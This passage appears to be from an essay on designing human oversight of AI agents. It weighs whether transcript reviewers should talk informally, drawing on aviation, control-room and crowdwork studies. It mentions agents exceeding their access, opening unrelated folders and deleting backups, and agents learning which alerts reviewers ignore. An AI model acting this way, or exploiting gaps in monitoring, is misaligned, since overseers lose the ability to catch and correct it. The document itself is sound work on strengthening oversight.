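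An attacker might trick reviewers into revealing their login details, or might bribe or threaten them. An attacker with a stolen login can act as the reviewer, and the system will record the actions as the reviewer's own. Ditz and colleagues consider criminals, foreign governments and AI agents that misuse their tools as possible attackers. The safeguards include encryption, network monitoring, simulated attacks, staff training and a secure way to report threats. Their model lists possible threats but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

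It represents the oversight staff as a single component, connected to users, managers, the AI system and an outside advisory board, so it covers messages that reach reviewers from elsewhere but not messages between reviewers. If reviewers were banned from talking to each other, all the outside routes would stay open, and users would still send reports and managers would still send instructions.

A ban would also stop reviewers from asking a colleague whether a strange request is genuine. Suppose a deceptive message goes to 20 reviewers, and each has a 30% chance of recognising it. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one will recognise it, but on average 14 won't. A quick warning from the first person to notice could protect many of the rest. A security team could send the same warning if reviewers report the message and the team responds before anyone acts on it.

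Informal conversation is more dangerous once a manipulator has won over a respected reviewer, because people are less suspicious of a familiar colleague's advice than of a stranger's email. Reviewers therefore have reason to ask for evidence when anyone recommends ignoring a type of alert.

### The case for letting reviewers talk

Several observations that mean little separately can be alarming together. Suppose an update may have given the company's agents more access than they should have, and the odds of such a fault are 1 to 100. A reviewer notices an agent opening a folder unrelated to its task, which is three times as likely if the fault exists. The odds become

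(1/100) × 3 = 3/100

which is a probability of about 3%. The reviewer reasonably carries on. Three colleagues each notice a different agent doing something similar. If the four observations are independent, the odds are

(1/100) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/100

or a probability of about 45%. A company that investigates whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10% would do nothing if the four reviewers kept quiet, and would investigate at once if they compared notes.

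The calculation is wrong if the four reports describe the same event, because the reviewer then has only one observation and the chance of a fault is still about 3%. In conversation, reviewers can easily mistake repeated accounts of one incident for independent evidence.

It also matters how many people looked and saw nothing. Suppose a reviewer sees such an anomaly in 30% of batches if the fault exists and in 10% if it doesn't. Each reviewer who sees none then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.9. With four anomalies in every case, the results are:

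| Reviewers who looked | Reviewers who saw an anomaly | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 45% |
| 8 | 4 | 23% |
| 12 | 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.4% |

Among 20 reviewers, about two would see an anomaly if there were no fault, and about six would if there were one. If four see an anomaly, a fault is about as likely as it seemed before the review. But people seldom tell a colleague that they have seen nothing unusual, so casual talk in a large team would make the danger seem much greater than it is. A log in which every reviewer marks "seen" or "not seen" would work better than either banning casual talk or relying on it.

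The other arguments for allowing informal communication are harder to quantify. Newcomers can ask colleagues questions they would be embarrassed to ask a manager. Colleagues can also pass on warnings that don't fit on a verdict form, such as "it gave the same excuse last week, just before it deleted the backups".

The evidence about learning is mixed. *Working in Pairs* (2018) reports an experiment with online workers who weren't overseeing AI. They produced significantly better work when they could communicate with a partner than when they worked alone, but the experience had little effect on how well they did the same type of task alone afterwards. A partner's help on short online tasks may teach less than months of working beside an experienced colleague. The improvement over working alone also doesn't show whether a company with two reviewers would get better results by letting them talk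 or by combining their separate verdicts.

### A gap in the research

No experiment seems to have varied informal communication among people overseeing an AI system. One search of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found six papers on oversight, and none appears to have done this. Such a small search could easily miss a relevant study, particularly in a psychology journal.

The gap would not be surprising, since Dhanorkar and colleagues describe most research on AI oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of narrow, mostly artificial checking tasks. Researchers have begun to follow overseers at work for longer. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) spent three months accompanying eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant. They asked which parts of the work a better interface can improve, so the study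 leaves open what the tutors should be free to tell each other. Evidence about talk itself has to come mainly from other kinds of work.

### Overhearing in control rooms

Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied London Underground control rooms, where staff managed trains rather than overseeing AI. The staff relied on unspoken habits to keep each other informed while doing their own jobs. A companion paper, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (1991), calls these habits "informal work practices".

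AcaWiki's summary of the companion paper describes a controller who was on the phone and ignoring a crisis on the train line. An assistant tried to get the controller's attention by glancing rapidly back and forth between the display of train positions and a monitor. No procedure would schedule such a signal, and a rule that confined communication to forms and meetings would exclude it.

The closest equivalent in the transcript company is two people with different jobs who respond to the same event, such as a reviewer watching a live agent and an operations manager who can halt it. Letting the reviewer overhear that the manager is about to restart the agent could prevent an accident. But when two reviewers owe the company separate verdicts on one transcript, a meaningful glance from the first to decide would reveal that verdict to the other.

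Heath and Luff closely observed how people coordinate. Their work can show that staff depend on informal cues, but it can't show how many incidents those cues prevent because it doesn't compare rooms with different rules. It also gives little guidance to companies whose reviewers work from home and can't overhear each other.

### The rule against conversation in the cockpit

*Flight crewmember duties* (eCFR, 1981), which crews call the "sterile cockpit" rule, bars airline pilots in the United States from nonessential conversation during critical phases of flight. These are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule also covers nonessential communication between the cockpit and the cabin.

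The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the rule to prevent distraction, as it explained in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981). It was not trying to keep the pilots' judgments independent. The rule limits when pilots may talk and what they may talk about, but they may still say anything that the safe operation of the aircraft requires. The nearest equivalent in AI oversight would be a rule against chatting while a reviewer watches a live agent.

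According to *Cockpit/Cabin Communication* (Chute and Wiener, 1996), the FAA made the rule because crews had flown working aircraft into the ground in several crashes in the 1970s. In the best-known case, the pilots had been chatting on the approach. Even with the rule in place, before a later crash at Dallas/Fort Worth, a flight attendant stood in the cockpit talking to the pilots for 17 minutes while they taxied and ran through their checklists. They took off without setting the flaps. Investigators blamed the captain for letting the conversation continue, and thought the crew might have discovered the mistake without it.

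But the rule also discouraged messages that pilots needed. On one flight, severe turbulence injured passengers and both cabin attendants. The attendants believed that the rule was in effect, so they didn't tell the pilots about the injuries until the aircraft had parked. If anything else had gone wrong during the landing, the pilots would have counted on help that the attendants couldn't give. In September 1995, a flight to Frankfurt landed in Brussels by mistake. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the cabin had live maps, and some of the crew wondered whether someone had hijacked the aircraft. The rule made them hesitate to call the cockpit even after they could tell that they weren't in Frankfurt.

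Chute and Wiener also surveyed 171 pilots and 129 flight attendants at two American airlines. One question described a flight attendant who notices, three minutes before departure, that the caterers have delivered no milk. Of the pilots, 64% wanted to know, including 24% who wanted to be told immediately even if the rule was in effect. Only 8% of the flight attendants would have told the cockpit. The rule lists ordering galley supplies as something that can wait, so the attendants understood it better on this point than many pilots did. The survey suggests that the two groups disagreed about which messages were welcome. It is weaker evidence that attendants would conceal a danger, because someone who doesn't report missing milk might still report smoke.

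The rule wasn't the only reason for silence. In March 1989, an airliner crashed on take-off from Dryden, Canada, with ice on its wings, killing 24 people. A flight attendant had seen wet snow building up but didn't call the cockpit, because her experience suggested that pilots didn't welcome such information from cabin crew. An off-duty pilot among the passengers was also worried but said nothing because he didn't want to intrude on the captain's authority. Lifting a restriction on communication wouldn't have removed either person's reason for staying silent.

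We can't tell from these cases whether the rule has caused more deaths than it has prevented. When a crew stays quiet and lands safely, nobody files an incident report, so the reports record the rule's failures much more often than its successes. The cases do show that the rule fails because the person who has to decide whether a message is essential is often the one who knows least about flying the aircraft. The attendants didn't even have an altimeter in the cabin to tell them when the aircraft was below 10,000 feet.

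A rule that let reviewers share only "important" observations would have the same weakness. Each of the four reviewers who saw an agent open an unrelated folder would correctly put the chance of a fault at about 3%, decide the observation wasn't important, and keep quiet. The rule would block the observations whose value comes from being combined.

Chute and Wiener would keep the aviation rule but tell cabin crew to pass on whatever they think the pilots should know, and let the captain say if the moment is bad. They also note that airliners once had a flight engineer in the cockpit, who could take a message from the cabin and decide whether to interrupt the captain. A company could give a coordinator a similar job. Reviewers would send every oddity to the coordinator, who reviews no transcripts and so has no verdict that their reports could bias. The coordinator could combine weak signals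 without spreading each reviewer's suspicions to the others.

### Whether people talk anyway

A ban on informal communication keeps reviewers' verdicts independent only if they obey it. The most detailed evidence on hidden contact comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as labelling images. Interviews and surveys in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, by Gray, Ali and colleagues, showed that workers helped each other with administration, shared news of good tasks and sometimes completed work together, even though the platform gives them no way to talk to each other. The people who hire them often assume that they work independently.

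Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, then measured how common such contact was. They paid workers $1 to answer a short survey and trade nicknames with any other workers they knew. Entering someone's nickname created a link. Of the 10,354 workers who took part, probably most of those active at the time, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link. About 90% of the links involved online forums outside the platform.

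Shared information probably reaches far more than 13.4% of the workers, because 59.1% said they used at least one forum. By these figures, about four in five forum users had no link to another worker, yet they could all read the same posts. A false claim about a task could reach them through a post, which a map of personal contacts would not show. Contact was also very uneven. Half of the linked workers had at most two links, while one had 321.

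The study shows that an employer can't assume two people answer independently just because its own software keeps them apart. It doesn't measure how people respond to a ban, because Mechanical Turk hadn't forbidden these people to talk. Most of them also weren't overseeing AI systems.

A dispute at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate and correct the output of Google's AI products, is closer to a ban on informal communication among AI reviewers. In January 2025, union members used the company's online social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that two weeks later the company announced that workers could no longer use those channels during working hours. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the union described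 a narrower policy, which banned talk about wages but allowed other topics unrelated to work. In a recording cited in both articles, a manager encouraged friendly chat but said that pay and days off weren't suitable subjects to share with everyone.

The restrictions may have silenced some workers and led others to talk in private channels. In its complaint, the union alleges that the dismissal of one organiser made his colleagues less willing to speak, but Fraizer reports that union membership tripled after the dismissal. Another worker shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members, and GlobalLogic dismissed him after a team leader got into the chat and saw the recording. These accounts come largely from the workers and their union, and the company declined to comment to Fraizer.

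The private chat could have existed before the policy, and nobody counted conversations before and after, so the evidence doesn't establish that the policy created the chat. A ban is likely to push some talk into private channels, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably depends on what people want to discuss. Workers with a grievance have a strong reason to find another place to talk, whereas someone with a mild suspicion about an AI agent may drop it. If so, a ban would be better at suppressing the weak signals that help oversight than the talk managers dislike.

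Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, although it expected them to be 97% accurate. Such a rule can be justified because moderators who agree on every answer beforehand no longer provide separate judgments. But moderators who are discouraged from asking each other need someone else to ask. Their errors won't necessarily be independent just because they don't talk, since two people who privately guess at the same unclear instruction may well make the same wrong guess.

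US law also limits what a company can forbid, because it protects employees' right to discuss their working conditions. Fraizer explains that an employer who lets people talk about other non-work subjects on the job must let them talk about working conditions too. Such talk can matter to oversight, since a complaint like "The quota leaves me 20 seconds per transcript" can also explain a falling hit rate.

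### A total ban, a delay or a recorded channel

The transcript company could forbid all informal talk about work, require silence on each transcript until both verdicts are in, or provide a shared channel that it records. The three rules fail in different ways:

| | Total ban | Silence until both verdicts are in | Shared recorded channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the same transcript | Separate if people obey | Separate if people obey | Separate only if nobody posts about open cases |
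| False rumour about an alert | May spread in private, where managers can't correct it | Can spread once verdicts are in, and affects later transcripts | Spreads quickly, but anyone can correct it |
| Weak signals | Stay apart unless a formal channel collects them | Come together after a delay | Come together at once |
| Newcomers' questions | Go to a supervisor or nowhere | Wait until the verdict is in | Get written answers that later recruits can read |
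| Sensitive material | Less of it circulates, though private copies are hard to find | Can leak in later conversations | Accumulates in one place, which the company must secure |

A total ban on informal communication would make most sense when a small team is working through a short, fixed set of cases, as in a test of how often two reviewers miss the same planted transcripts. Contact would spoil the measurement, and reviewers have little to teach each other in an afternoon. In permanent work, the ban's benefits depend on reviewers obeying it, which managers can't easily check.

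Making two reviewers wait to discuss a transcript until both have judged it keeps their verdicts on that transcript separate. When they do talk, though, one can still persuade the other that permission alerts are noise, which affects how the other judges every later transcript with that alert. The delay also holds up useful warnings. If the rule covers whole batches and a batch takes two days, reviewers who each see an anomaly on Monday morning can't compare notes until Tuesday evening. The rule therefore needs an exception for urgent harm, or a coordinator reviewers can speak to at any time.

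Whether a recorded channel beats a ban on rumours depends on how well it corrects them. If a share f of reviewers believes the false rumour about permission alerts, and the company pairs reviewers at random from a large team, an average pair catches

1 − (0.2 + 0.3f)²

of the harmful transcripts with that alert. Suppose a ban keeps the rumour from half of the reviewers. Then f is 0.5 and pairs catch 88%. In a recorded channel everyone may read the rumour, but if four in five then accept a correction, f is 0.2 and pairs catch 93%. If only one in five accepts it, they catch 81%. (These shares are invented.) The channel thus needs somebody who reads it regularly and has the counts to check what people claim.

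A record is also useful to other overseers. Gaube and colleagues mention a compliance officer who monitors communication between an AI system's frontline operators and its developers, and such an officer could examine a written channel. But reviewers will write less freely if they expect a manager to use their posts against them. The company could limit who reads the channel and for what purpose, and leave discussion of pay and managers out of it. It should also ask reviewers to refer to transcripts by number instead of pasting their contents. The AI agents under review should not have access to the channel, because they might learn from it which alerts people ignore.

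The delay and the recorded channel can be used together. Reviewers could wait to discuss transcripts still under review but post observations about patterns at any time, stating how many cases support each one. They would still judge each transcript separately, but a persuasive post could lead them all to miss the same problems.

Splitting the reviewers into two groups would reduce that risk. Reviewers could discuss patterns only within their own group, and each transcript would go to one reviewer from each group. If one group came to believe a false rumour, pairs would catch 90% of the affected transcripts rather than 75%. However, the split could also divide weak signals between the groups. If two of the four folder anomalies turned up in each group, and nobody else had looked, each group would put the chance of a fault at only about 8%, compared with 45% for all four together. A coordinator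 who heard from both groups could combine the observations.

A company could compare such rules by planting harmful transcripts and having teams switch between rules from month to month, as the Dutch screening programme did with blind and open reading. Fifty planted transcripts under each rule would usually be enough to distinguish a pair of reviewers that catches 75% of them from a pair that catches 96%, but distinguishing 92% from 96% would take about 550 under each rule. The company would also need several teams, because a rumour can affect everyone in a team at once, and one team's result might depend mostly on whether a rumour started that month.
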